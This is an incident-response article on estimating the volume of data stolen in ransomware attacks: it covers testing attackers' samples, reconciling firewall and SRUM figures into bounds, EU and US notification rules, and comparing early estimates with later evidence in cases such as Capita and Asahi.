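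A sample can be misleading about whose systems were breached, and suppliers are a common reason. The Gentlemen ransomware group stole a project document about a Turkish company from a British software consultancy, then used it to attack the Turkish company. If that document appeared in a sample, it would prove only that someone had stolen data from the consultancy. In June 2024, LockBit named the US Federal Reserve as a victim but posted files belonging to a different institution, Evolve Bank & Trust, according to Arete's *LockBit Claims to Have U.S. Federal Reserve Data*.

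### Asking for files the victim chooses

A stronger test is to pick some files from the listing and ask the attackers to send them. Attackers who copied only the names can't do this. The company should first make sure it has shut them out of the network, or they could fetch the files when asked.

A victim asking attackers for sample files shouldn't request the ones it is most worried about. In *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023) argue that attackers often can't tell how valuable stolen files are, because there may be millions of them in a language the attackers don't read. A request for "merger-draft.docx" would suggest to them that the file is valuable. Picking files at random avoids this.

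This test is easy to confuse with the "test decryption" that many groups offer. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs LockBit's usual script from 51 negotiations in the leaked records. In one standard message, the group invites the victim to upload a few encrypted files, in an archive of up to 10 MB, for it to decrypt. If LockBit returns readable files, that shows it has a working key, but it isn't evidence of theft, because the victim supplied the files.

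### Why a sample can't be scaled up

Suppose attackers send 20 files, and 15 of them are passport scans. This doesn't show that three-quarters of the stolen files are passports, because the attackers chose those 20 to frighten the company and may have searched for the word "passport" to find them.

The number of files in a sample is a poor guide to the size of the theft, because attackers who stole 20 files could send the same sample as attackers who stole two million. The size of the first release is also a poor guide. Researchers quoted by Computer Weekly say established groups typically spread out their disclosures to strengthen their position in negotiations.

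A random selection is different because the attackers don't control it. If they hold a share *p* of the files in a listing, the chance that they can supply all of *n* files picked at random is *pⁿ*. Attackers who hold half the files have about a 0.1% chance of supplying ten out of ten. Setting *pⁿ* to 5% gives the smallest share that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Files picked at random, all supplied | Smallest plausible share of the listing held |
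|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

Few attackers would agree to 100 requests for sample files, but they might agree to ten if the files are small. A refusal is hard to interpret because the attackers may just be impatient.

These shares refer to the number of files. If the listing totals 600 GB and a few database backups make up 400 GB of it, the attackers could hold 97% of the files but only a third of the data. To test the volume, the company should pick files at random, with each file's chance of selection proportional to its size. If the attackers could then supply all 100 picks, they would almost certainly hold at least 582 GB of the 600 GB. Many of the picks would be huge, so the company could ask for hashes of those files instead and compare them with hashes from a backup.

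Investigators can also use a random selection to estimate what the stolen files contain, without the attackers' cooperation. Suppose a listing of 200,000 files matches a backup. Reviewers open the backup copies of 400 listed files chosen at random and find personal data in 60, or 15%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so between 23,000 and 37,000 of the listed files probably contain personal data.

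A random sample of files doesn't give the number of people affected. If one spreadsheet among 200,000 files names 40,000 employees, a random sample of 400 files has a 0.2% chance of including it. Reviewers should search separately for large spreadsheets and databases.

Random selection covers only the files in the attackers' listing, so it can't detect stolen files that they left out. An upper bound on the whole theft still has to come from network records or from the amount of data the attackers could reach.

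### Why attackers exaggerate

In the Dutch cases, the average opening demand was about €2.96 million when the researchers believed attackers had stolen data and €0.47 million otherwise. Part of the difference may exist because attackers steal more often from large companies, but the difference still gives attackers a good reason to claim they stole data.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues model the victim's decision whether to pay as a game. Recovering without a key costs the victim *V*, publication of stolen data costs *T*, and paying involves legal and other costs of *L*. Before hearing from the attackers, the victim puts the probability of theft at *α*. If the victim believes nothing was stolen, it will pay at most *V* − *L*. If every attacker claims a theft, true or not, the victim learns nothing from the claim and will pay up to *V* + *αT* − *L*. A false claim is therefore profitable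 whenever faking the proof costs less than *αT*.

With the researchers' illustrative values of *α* = 0.6, *T* = 10, *L* = 10 and *V* = 20, the victim will pay at most 10 without a claim and 16 with one. It would pay up to 20 if it knew the theft was real, so bluffers also cost real thieves money. The researchers conclude that attackers will most likely claim a theft whether or not one happened. This prediction uses rough estimates and a model that leaves out bargaining, but it's a good reason to give an unsupported claim very little weight.

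In the model, making proof of theft harder to fake can benefit attackers. In one example, raising the cost of false proof from 2.5 to 7.5 increases their average profit from 3.95 to 4.95, because victims can then trust the proof and attackers with real data can charge more.

Bluffing may be less profitable now, because fewer victims pay to keep data private. Coveware reports that in the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of its clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes a 2025 campaign by the CL0P group against users of Oracle's business software. Very few victims engaged with the group, even though most couldn't work out what it had taken, which should have made exaggeration easy.

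### Why some attackers are accurate

Ransomware groups deal repeatedly with the same negotiators and response firms, so a group known for lying will find it harder to get victims to pay. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) covers 481 attacks and 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 groups. In one transcript, the Akira group opens by saying that it is preparing a list of the data it took. Once the victim replies, Akira admits that it took none and asks for $1 million for decryption alone. The opening was probably a stock message, so a claim in a group's first message deserves less weight than an answer to a direct question.

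At least nine of the 119 victims in that study who paid faced further demands, but none of those demands concerned stolen data that the attackers had failed to delete. Compass Security's *LockBit breach* (2025) counted 16 payments in 208 leaked chats and found that every victim who paid received a decryption tool, though LockBit's managers had to step in twice. The tools didn't always work well. Forescout describes a Chinese manufacturer that paid $6,000 and still couldn't recover many of its files.

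LockBit was much less honest about deletion. When police took over its systems in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid and been promised that it would be deleted. Victims quickly find out whether a decryption key works, but they can't see what remains on the attackers' servers. Reputation probably keeps groups honest mainly about things victims can check, and victims often can't check the total volume of stolen data.

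Accurate proof can also make a victim less willing to pay. In one of the six Dutch cases, a list of archives did convince a victim with working backups to pay, but in another, the victim read the file tree, decided that the data didn't matter and refused. The attackers then published the data. Attackers with real data therefore have a reason to withhold a listing, so a missing listing doesn't show that they are bluffing.

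Attackers' private records are better evidence than what they write for victims. In April 2026 a British consultancy said publicly that attackers had accessed only "typical business data" such as contacts and contracts. The attackers, a group called The Gentlemen, claimed far more in their draft ransom letter, including login credentials and details of customers' systems. Both sides had reasons to distort the truth. But in leaked internal chats, which weren't meant to impress a victim, the attackers discussed using the consultancy's data against a Turkish company. That supports at least part of their claim.

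### Limits on downloading published data

Downloading the files a group has published to check its claims carries legal risks. GuidePoint's researchers didn't download the data that 0APT posted, citing "applicable laws". Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, though there are defences, including preventing crime. A victim can consent to the retrieval of its own data, but the same archive may hold data belonging to its customers or another victim. Some leaked files, such as child abuse images, are illegal to possess in most countries.

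The company should take legal advice before having one specialist team make a single copy of the archives. The archives may contain malware, so the team should open them on an isolated machine with no connection to the company's network. It should also encrypt its copy and restrict access to it, because a second theft would harm the same people again.

Leak sites usually run on Tor, an anonymity network that is often very slow. At 1 MB per second, downloading 600 GB takes about a week, so it makes sense to start with the file listing, if the group has posted one, and the first few kilobytes of an archive. A normal ZIP file begins with the letters "PK" and a 7-Zip archive with "7z". The random data from 0APT had no such marker, so this check could have saved an analyst a week of downloading.

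## Combining the evidence into a range

After counting bytes, reconstructing commands and reading the attackers' claims, investigators usually have several figures for one theft, and they rarely match. The figures cover different hours and measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. It works better to decide whether each figure is a minimum, a maximum or a probable value for the amount of data the attackers sent.

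### Five figures for one upload

In an invented case, attackers upload archives from a PC at a German company from 21:00 on a Friday in June to 06:00 on Saturday. The company's firewall keeps 12 hours of logs. An IT manager exports them at noon on Saturday, so the log starts at midnight and misses the first three hours of the nine-hour upload.

| Source | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
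| Firewall | 420 GB | Traffic to an unfamiliar hosting company, midnight to 06:00 |
| SRUM on the PC | 540 GB | Bytes sent by a renamed copy of Rclone over all nine hours |
| Firewall's rate, extended | 630 GB | 70 GB an hour for nine hours |
| Line speed | 810 GB | 200 megabits per second for nine hours |
| Attackers | 1.2 TB | Their first message |

The average of these is 720 GB, which none of the evidence supports.

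### Making the figures comparable

The investigator first converts both records to the same time zone. SRUM uses UTC, two hours behind German summer time, so its entries for the upload run from 19:00 to 04:00. Someone who forgot to convert them and compared midnight to 06:00 in both records would catch only the last four hours of the upload in SRUM, and would find about 270 GB there against 420 GB on the firewall. The time-zone error alone would create a 150 GB gap that could be mistaken for a serious conflict between the records. Clocks can also be wrong, and at 70 GB an hour, a firewall clock that is off by four minutes puts nearly 5 GB in the wrong hour.

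Next, the investigator notes what each figure covers. The firewall log covers one internet line for six of the nine hours, and SRUM covers one PC for all nine. The speed limit applies to one line, and nobody knows what the attackers' figure covers. Kroll suggests that lawyers ask the examiner about gaps left by short log retention or recovery work. If a machine's records are missing, they should also ask whether there is any sign that the attackers used it.

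The figures also need a common unit, here decimal gigabytes of payload. Assuming 5% overhead, the firewall's 420 GB contains 420 ÷ 1.05 = 400 GB of payload. SRUM may include some overhead too. For the six hours that both records cover, it shows 405 GB, about 1% more than the firewall's payload. If SRUM is too high by the same proportion for the whole night, its 540 GB total is about 7 GB too high, which is too little to matter.

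The 5% overhead is an assumption. Packet headers alone add at least 2.7%, so the payload could be as high as 409 GB. It's safest to assume high overhead for the lower bound and low overhead for the upper bound, so that a wrong guess doesn't make the range too narrow.

The last step before setting bounds is to remove double counting. The attackers built their archives on one PC and copied them to a second, which uploaded them, so the SRUM databases on both PCs show about 540 GB sent for the same data. Adding the two figures gives 1.08 TB, which is close enough to the attackers' figure of 1.2 TB to be mistaken for confirmation of it. That total is more than the internet connection can carry in nine hours, so anyone who has already calculated that limit should notice the error.

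### The lower bound

The lower bound is 400 GB, because the firewall recorded that much payload going to an outside address the company had never used. SRUM's higher figure can't serve as the lower bound, because the 135 GB it recorded before midnight could in principle have gone to another machine in the office.

This is a lower bound on what the attackers sent. They may hold less if Rclone had to send some files more than once, so the investigator should write "sent" in the finding unless they have checked for repeated uploads. The bound also depends on who owns the outside address, and would fall to zero if the owner turned out to be the company's new backup provider.

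### The best estimate

The best estimate is 540 GB. SRUM is the only source that measured the whole upload, and its figure closely matches the firewall's for the six hours that both recorded.

The program was probably doing the same thing all night. It is much less likely that it spent the first three hours copying files inside the building and then switched to the internet at about midnight, just when the firewall log begins. The log begins then only because the IT manager exported it at noon, which the attackers couldn't have known.

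The 630 GB figure, or 600 GB without overhead, assumes that the upload ran at the same speed before and after midnight, but SRUM shows that it was slower at first. The program sent 30, 45 and 60 GB in the first three hours, then about 67 GB an hour. It was probably slower because the upload kept having to wait for the next archive. The file table on the other PC shows that the attackers were still creating archives until 23:50.

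Without SRUM, extrapolating from the transfer rate in the firewall logs might be the only way to estimate the missing hours, and it would need a second assumption about when the upload began. A start at 23:00 would give 490 GB of traffic instead of 630 GB. An investigator who reports an extrapolated figure should state both assumptions next to it.

Each remaining disagreement should have an explanation that somebody has checked. The best estimate is 140 GB above the lower bound, with 135 GB from the hours missing from the firewall log and 5 GB from the difference between the two counters. If nobody can explain a gap, the report should call it unexplained, since such gaps sometimes turn out to be a second upload.

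### The upper bound

The line could have carried at most 810 GB in nine hours. The firewall log could lower that limit, because it recorded 420 GB leaving in the last six hours. If only the first three hours are unknown, at most 690 GB could have left, which is the 420 GB in the log plus 90 GB for each unknown hour.

That lower maximum holds only if the firewall logged all outgoing traffic after midnight and the attackers sent nothing to any other address. The investigator hasn't checked either condition yet, so the maximum stays at 810 GB, a figure that doesn't depend on any log.

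Within the range of 400 to 810 GB, a total near 540 GB is much more likely than one near 810 GB. The range isn't a statistical margin of error, so it has no confidence level such as 95%.

### Can the attackers' claim be true?

The attackers claim 1.2 TB, well above the upper bound, but the line speed doesn't rule this out because they may be counting the original files rather than the compressed archives. Allowing for headers, the line could have carried about 789 GB of archives. At a compression ratio of 1.5 to 1, those would hold about 1.18 TB of files, which the attackers could have rounded up to 1.2 TB.

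But the claim could be true at that ratio only if the upload had used the whole line for nine hours, and both counters show that it ran more slowly. At the best estimate of 540 GB, the attackers would have needed a ratio of about 2.2 to 1, which is plausible only if they took mostly text and spreadsheets.

The investigator can test the ratio by compressing a backup of the same folders with the same program. If the result is 2.2 to 1, the claim is probably honest. If it is 1.5 to 1, the attackers probably took about 810 GB of files (the match with the line's limit is a coincidence) and exaggerated by nearly half. Neither result would show that the claim is about this upload, so the investigator still needs to test the file listings and samples.

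### A second way out

Now suppose the accounts department finds a bill for a second internet line, a 100-megabit backup connection that bypasses the main firewall. Nobody logged its traffic. It could have carried 405 GB in the same nine hours, which raises the upper bound to 1,215 GB. The attackers' claim of 1.2 TB could now be roughly true even if it refers to the size of compressed archives.

The lower bound stays at 400 GB because a second line doesn't change what the firewall recorded on the main one. The best estimate for this PC stays at 540 GB, but it may no longer be a good estimate of the whole theft, since another machine could have used the second line. IBM found nearly two dozen machines uploading directly to several cloud accounts in one case, so a careful count on one of them would probably have missed most of the data.

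Unrecorded time weakens the upper bound in the same way. The nine hours come from the activity of one program on one PC. If the attackers had been in the network for a week, each extra day without records would raise the bound by as much as 2.16 TB at 200 megabits per second.

Investigators should therefore state an upper bound with its conditions, such as "at most 810 GB, provided that no data left the network by another line or outside those nine hours." They can check the conditions by listing every line the company pays for, asking the provider for usage graphs, and looking in SRUM for unfamiliar Wi-Fi networks. If they can't rule out another route or find out its capacity, network evidence gives no upper bound, and the only limit is the total size of the data the attackers could reach.

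### Wording the findings

There is no agreed standard for words such as "likely" in these reports, so investigators should define the ones they use. Four are usually enough:

| Wording | Evidence behind it | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A record of the transfer, with no credible innocent explanation | The attackers sent at least 400 GB between midnight and 06:00 |
| Likely | Good evidence that points one way, with a gap in it | They sent about 540 GB in total |
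| Possible | Nothing rules it out, but little supports it | They took 1.2 TB of original files |
| Unable to determine | No usable record | Whether they sent anything over the second line |

Each word such as "confirmed" should apply to one specific finding. If a report calls the theft "confirmed", readers may think the investigators also confirmed the 540 GB figure or a list of stolen files.

Kroll's examiners become more confident that a theft happened as they find more signs of it on a machine, such as keyword searches, staged folders and file-syncing tools. Most of these are signs of preparation, and attackers who searched for files, staged them and installed Rclone may still have lost their connection before sending anything. Several such signs can justify calling a theft "likely", but calling it "confirmed" requires evidence of the transfer itself. Kroll also advises asking IT staff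 whether a tool is the company's own, because a syncing program that the company uses every day isn't a sign of theft.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, included a similar scale in a draft breach-reporting form it adopted in June 2026. The *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026) lets companies report that personal data was exfiltrated or disclosed, that it likely was, that it was not, that they can't assess this, or that they haven't determined it yet.

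Companies can choose "to be determined" only in an incomplete report, to be updated later. This keeps pending findings separate from those that can never be established, and an investigator's own report could usefully do the same. To say that nothing was taken, a company needs "reasonable evidence", so an empty log from a firewall that wasn't recording wouldn't be enough. The "likely" option is oddly labelled "no evidence", which presumably means no direct evidence. The form has no option for "possible", so a company that considers theft possible would have to choose between "likely" and "not possible to assess".

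The form gives the size of a breach in people and records, and both numbers can be exact or approximate. According to the form, a count of records alone can mislead, because five types of data about 100 people and 100 types about five people both count as 500 records. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 5 August 2026 and was then due to decide when national authorities would start using it.

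### When US health data may have been stolen

When an investigator reports "unable to determine", the victim still has to decide whom to tell. For American hospitals, health insurers and many of their contractors, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) set a default assumption. *§ 164.402 Definitions*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), treats any access to patient data that the rules don't permit as a presumed breach, with a few narrow exceptions. A hospital can rebut the presumption by showing a "low probability" that the data was compromised, based on at least four factors: what kind of data was involved, who got at it, whether they actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

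HHS's *FACT SHEET*, the US health department's guidance on ransomware, goes further and treats encrypting patient data as acquiring it, because the attackers have "taken possession or control of the information". A hospital must therefore presume a breach after a ransomware attack even if no data left its network. The hospital also has the burden of proof, according to the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, so missing logs count against it.

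If the company in the invented case were an American hospital, the three hours missing from its firewall log would matter less because SRUM covers them. The second line would be a bigger problem, since the hospital would have no record to support a claim that no data left through it.

But the presumption doesn't give an estimate of how much data was stolen. Within 60 days of discovering the breach, a hospital has to notify everyone whose data it reasonably believes the attackers accessed or took. That includes patients whose files the attackers opened but didn't take, regardless of how many bytes left the network.

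HHS suggests that hospitals can support their case by identifying the exact malware and what it is programmed to do, including whether it tries to send data out. This works less well for double extortion, because attackers may upload data with a separate tool such as Rclone before encrypting it, and analyzing a program that only encrypts files won't show what they took.

Hospitals don't have to notify anyone if they had already encrypted the patient data to an approved standard and the attackers couldn't read it. Full-disk encryption often doesn't protect the data in this way, because a running computer automatically decrypts files for whoever is logged in and may do the same for the ransomware.

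### What European guidance expects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes a different approach. A company must notify the regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. The regulation doesn't state what to assume about a theft when the logs are missing, but the regulators' guidance leads to a similar result.

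The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) describe several fictional ransomware attacks. In the mildest, a small manufacturer's logs of all outgoing data show that none was stolen. The company had also encrypted its data and restores it from backup within hours. It has to document the attack but needn't notify anyone. In another, an agricultural company has equally good logs but no encryption or electronic backup, and has to notify the regulator.

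In discussing the agricultural company, the EDPB warns that sophisticated malware can edit logs. Unless the company sent copies of its logs to a central log server, a missing entry doesn't prove that no data was stolen. When a company is uncertain about what the attackers did, "the worse scenario should be considered".

In the German company's case, that means assessing the risk to people as if the attackers had taken the 135 GB from before midnight, and as if that data included the most sensitive files they could plausibly have chosen. In its notification, the company should still give the regulator the range and say which parts it has confirmed, rather than state that the attackers definitely took 810 GB.

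The guidelines also tell companies not to wait for a detailed forensic examination before deciding whether to notify. The deadline is normally 72 hours after a company becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) defines a company as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that someone has compromised personal data. A company that receives a ransom demand and then confirms the attack on its systems meets that definition. If the German company confirmed the attack at noon on Saturday, its first report would be due by noon on Tuesday, probably before anyone had compared the SRUM data with the firewall records.

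The company can meet that deadline because the GDPR allows approximate numbers and lets it add details later. Waiting for a precise figure is riskier because failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. Regulators can also act against a company that judged a risk to be unlikely and turned out to be wrong.

These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their own position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations can begin only once the Parliament has settled its position too. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas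 quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported that no obligation had changed by early November. If the higher threshold becomes law, companies with poor logs will have a stronger incentive to assume that little was taken, and the EDPB's advice to consider the worse scenario will matter more.

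## How estimates compared with later evidence

Investigators rarely find out how accurate their estimate was. They can check it only if better evidence turns up later, usually because the attackers publish the data, someone finishes a longer review of the files, or a regulator investigates.

### What makes a comparison fair

Later evidence can fairly test an estimate only if someone recorded the estimate before that evidence appeared. The British Library's figure of about 600 GB comes from a report it published in March 2024, after Rhysida had released the data, so a close match with the released data would prove nothing. Jisc's count of 440 GB is a better test because Jisc got the figure from its own traffic records when the Library told it about the attack.

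An estimate can be fairly compared with a later figure only if both measure the same thing in the same units. A firewall's count of outbound bytes is best compared with the size of the published archives before unpacking, plus a few percent for packet headers. This works only if the attackers published the same archives they uploaded, and they may have repacked the files before publishing them. An estimate of the number of people affected should be compared with a later count that treats duplicates the same way.

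The comparison also requires that the attackers published everything they took. A partial leak can show that an estimate was too low but not that it was too high. If investigators estimated 500 GB of archives, a 700 GB leak would prove them wrong, but after a 200 GB leak they could still be right, because the group may be holding back the other 300 GB.

When a company corrects its own count, it often works from the same files with the same contractor, so the later figure may contain some of the original mistakes.

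### Which thefts leave later evidence

Published data exists mainly for victims who didn't pay. When payment prevents publication, outsiders can't check the victim's estimate. Payment doesn't always lead to deletion, however. Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, paid the BlackCat group $22 million in 2024 to delete its data, according to HIPAA Journal. BlackCat then shut down without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner had kept a copy and took it to another group, RansomHub, which demanded a second payment but didn't receive one.

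A group that publishes stolen data may still withhold much of it. BlackCat attacked the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth in April 2023. Lawyers Weekly's *Inside HWL Ebsworth’s plan to manage a 4TB data leak* reports that the group claimed to have stolen more than 4 TB and posted 1.4 TB, about a third. The release was online for only three weeks, according to the firm's own account, *Cyber Incident*.

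A partial leak can show that an estimate was too low but not that it was too high, so a collection of leaks makes investigators look more prone to underestimating than they are. Suppose attackers steal 400 GB from each of 100 companies, and investigators estimate 200 GB at half the companies and 800 GB at the other half. The attackers publish everything they took from 20 companies and 300 GB from each of another 20. If each group has equal numbers of low and high estimates, the leaks can reveal 20 underestimates but only 10 overestimates.

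The full leaks show that ten estimates were too low and ten were too high. The partial leaks show that another ten were too low, but they don't reveal the remaining ten overestimates, because a partial leak of 300 GB is consistent with an estimate of 800 GB. A researcher would therefore count 20 underestimates and ten overestimates, although there were 20 of each.

Regulators' findings have a different bias, because the most detailed ones tend to concern large breaches at companies with poor security. The British outsourcing company Capita took 58 hours to respond properly to a security alert, although its target was one hour, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). A company that responds so slowly may also be worse than average at measuring how much data was stolen.

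### Capita's two corrections

Capita runs services such as pension administration for other organisations. ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives an unusually detailed history of its figures.

The attackers got into Capita's network on 22 March 2023. At 17:26 on 29 March, they began sending data out through SystemBC, malware that relays traffic, over the channel they used to control Capita's machines. The first transfer was 827.25 MB, and the total by this route reached 1.76 GB. On 30 March they began uploading about 973 GB more from several systems, mostly with Rclone. They began deploying the ransomware at 00:22 on 31 March.

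The ICO puts the total stolen at about 974.84 GB. Investigators who had found only the first route, SystemBC, would have reported about 0.18% of that.

The larger figure is physically plausible. Sending 973 GB within 24 hours requires an average of 90 megabits per second, which a company with tens of thousands of employees could easily support. But the ICO doesn't check the total against published data, so the two decimal places aren't evidence of accuracy. Capita never gave the regulator a complete breakdown of the 974.84 GB, and the ICO doesn't suggest that all of it was personal data.

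Capita made large corrections to its count of people. Data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Capita was a controller for its own staff records, for example, and a processor for the pension schemes it ran for clients.

On 4 January 2024, nine months after the attack, Capita told the ICO that it was the controller for 1,096,942 of the people affected and a processor for 2,940,554. Both counts came from forensic work by an outside contractor. On 6 September, Capita revised them to 631,816 and 6,024,221 respectively. It described the January figures as "accurate with the information available at the time".

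The controller figure had been 74% too high, by about 465,000 people, because the contractor had counted some people more than once. The processor figure had left out about 3.1 million people, more than half of the later figure. Capita said this was because nobody had analysed the pension services it managed. The two errors partly cancelled out, so the combined total rose by only 65%, from 4.04 million to 6.66 million.

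The explanation for the second error looks incomplete. Capita's pensions company held 5,741,544 of the 6,024,221 processor records, and the other Capita companies held 282,677. If the January count had left out all the pension records, it should have come to roughly 283,000 people, not 2.9 million. The count may have included some pension records or contained duplicates of its own, or the pensions company may have held a lot of data unrelated to pensions, but the ICO doesn't say which.

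Even the corrected total may be slightly too high. The ICO adds the two groups together and treats the sum as a number of people, but a Capita employee who also belonged to a pension scheme that Capita ran for a client could be counted twice.

This evidence doesn't test the estimate of how many bytes were stolen. Capita could have known the exact volume and still left three million people out of its count. A record of what the review had covered, like the ones investigators keep for firewall logs, would have been more useful than a more accurate byte count. If the estimate had read "2.9 million, with the pension services not yet analysed", everyone would have known that the figure could rise a great deal.

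Capita also distinguished between people whose data the attackers took and people the attack affected in some way. It told the ICO on 24 September that it couldn't give an exact number for the second group, because only its clients knew how many customers they had.

### Counts of people at Change Healthcare and Asahi

Change Healthcare's count of people affected also rose. On 1 May 2024, Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth Group, told a congressional hearing that the attack had affected "maybe a third" of all Americans, according to CRN's *Change Healthcare Breach Affected 100M People*. A third of the US population was about 113 million. The company's count reached 192.7 million by 31 July 2025, about 1.7 times as many.

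In July 2024 the company reported 500 affected people to the US health department. This was a placeholder filed during the investigation, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. Treating it as an estimate would wrongly suggest that the company underestimated the number by a factor of 385,400.

TechTarget's *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million* describes the other figure, 100 million, as UnitedHealth's initial estimate. The company had told the department that it had sent approximately 100 million notices by 22 October 2024. This figure counts only notices already sent, so it is a lower bound on the number of people the company would eventually notify.

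On 26 November 2025, two months after the attack, the brewer Asahi submitted what it called a final report to Japan's data protection regulator, according to Asahi Group's *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025). The company's investigation confirmed that 18 sets of personal data had leaked and found that another 1,914,000 might have.

Less than three months later, the confirmed figure was 115,513 sets of information, according to Jiji Press' *Cyberattack Causes Leak of 115,000 Sets of Info from Asahi Group* (2026). Most were the names and phone numbers of people at client companies, and 5,117 were the names and addresses of current and former employees.

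The confirmed count had grown more than 6,400-fold, but Asahi's November statement wasn't false. If the newly confirmed sets were all among the 1,914,000, the later figure fell within the original range, at about 6% of the upper end. That range was too wide to be very informative. Reading "18 confirmed" as an estimate would have greatly understated the theft, and reading 1.9 million as the number stolen may have overstated it.

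Asahi's numbers may still not be final. In July 2026, Asahi Group announced in *Regarding Personal Information That May Have Been Exposed Due to a Cyberattack* (2026) that it had reassessed the scope of the data that might have been exposed.

Early counts often reflect how much of the data somebody has reviewed, and reviews are slow. Staff at HWL Ebsworth had spent about 5,000 hours on their review by mid-June 2023 and hadn't finished. PublicTechnology's *Synnovis concludes probe into complex NHS cyberattack* (2025) reports that Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, needed more than 16 months to complete its investigation of a June 2024 attack.

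Covenant Health, an American hospital group, notified the state of Maine on 11 July 2025 of an attack in May. It sent letters to more patients on 31 December, after finishing most of its analysis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Covenant Health alerts more patients in breach*. When a legal deadline falls before the review is complete, the first count will tend to be too low.

### Byte counts and published files

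The British Library attack is the best available test of a byte count. Jisc saw 440 GB leaving the network. Computer Weekly's *Rhysida gang stole hundreds of gigabytes of British Library data* puts the published data at 573 GB in more than 490,000 files, or 1.3 times as much, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Rhysida said that the data it published was 90% of what it had stolen and that it had sold the rest. If that's true, the whole theft was about 637 GB, or 1.45 times Jisc's figure. Nobody outside the group can easily check the claim, and if the auction had failed, the group might well have lied about finding a buyer.

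Compression could account for both ratios, so neither shows that Jisc missed anything. The archives would have to be about 23% smaller than the originals to fit 573 GB of files into 440 GB of traffic, or about 31% smaller to fit 637 GB. The Library could check this by compressing its own copy of the published files.

Termite, the group that attacked the Australian fertility clinic Genea, claimed to have stolen about 700 GB, according to Bitdefender's *‘Termite’ Claims Attack on Australian IVF Clinic Genea*. The clinic found that the attackers had sent a larger amount, 940.7 GB, to a rented server at the hosting company DigitalOcean on 14 February 2025, according to teiss' *Termite ransomware group claims massive data theft from Genea's systems*.

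This gap may exist because the attackers sent some files more than once after failed uploads, or counted only the data they kept. Compression can't explain it, because compressed traffic would be smaller than the original files. Units and packet headers could explain only part of it. If Termite meant gibibytes, its figure of 700 would be 752 GB, and 5% overhead would bring the traffic to about 789 GB, leaving about 150 GB unexplained.

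The group published data on 26 February, and Genea analysed it to work out whom to notify. The Nightly's *Genea Fertility cyber attack* reports that the clinic didn't say how many people were affected. Without the size of the published data, neither the 940.7 GB figure nor the 700 GB figure can be checked.

The attackers who breached HWL Ebsworth claimed to have stolen more than 4 TB. A 2024 court judgment put the whole theft at 3.6 TB and 2.4 million files, according to Bird & Bird's *Orders against unknown persons*. The difference may only be one of units, since 4 decimal terabytes is 3.64 TiB, which Windows would label "TB". The attackers' claim was therefore probably about right, although it would have looked nearly three times too high if compared only with the 1.4 TB they published.

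The judgment's figure of 3.6 TB may not be independent evidence, however. The firm's reviewers were checking the stolen data against a list of files, and it's unclear whether the figure came from the firm's own records or from material the attackers supplied. It also can't be used to check the investigators' accuracy without an earlier estimate from them.

### Well-documented thefts with a figure missing

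The later evidence is unusually good for the attack on Xplain, a Swiss company that supplied software to the police and other authorities. The Play group published about 1.3 million files on 14 June 2023, and the Swiss government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) downloaded and sorted them. According to the NCSC's *Xplain hack* (2024), the release was presumably everything the group had stolen. But there is no earlier estimate of the volume to compare with the release.

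The Swiss federal police, Fedpol, initially said the attackers had reached only simulated, anonymous test data, according to Security Affairs' *Xplain data breach report*. The later analysis found 9,040 files belonging to the federal government, of which 4,779 contained personal data, 121 were classified and four contained readable passwords. About 95% of the government's files belonged to the justice and police department, which includes Fedpol. Fedpol's claim was therefore probably wrong, although the NCSC's announcement doesn't list Fedpol's files separately.

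Only about 65,000 of the 1.3 million files (5%) were relevant to the government, so it could have learned little about its own losses from an accurate total.

The Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024) alleges that attackers took about 520 GB of data from the health insurer Medibank and published data between 9 November and 1 December 2022. It doesn't give the size of the published data, so the two amounts can't be compared. The 520 GB may also not have been an early estimate, because the Commissioner filed the statement in June 2024.

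The City of Dallas estimated that the Royal group took 1.169 TB before encrypting the city's systems in May 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *City of Dallas Details Ransomware Attack Impact, Costs*. No published data is available to confirm that volume. StateScoop reported that the theft affected more than 30,000 people and that officials warned the number might rise. The city gave its estimate to three decimal places, but whether it is that precise depends entirely on the logs behind it.

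In other cases, no first estimate is available to compare with later counts. Synnovis gave no count of the people affected, although analysts at CaseMatrix studied the published data and put the number above 900,000, according to The Record. The ICO found that attackers had taken and published the data of 633,887 people from a British water company (*Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc*, 2026).

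Estimates of zero need separate treatment because dividing by zero gives no ratio. Mondaq's *Penalties awarded for breach of the Privacy Act* describes one such case at Medlab, where investigators found no theft and the attackers then published 86 GB.

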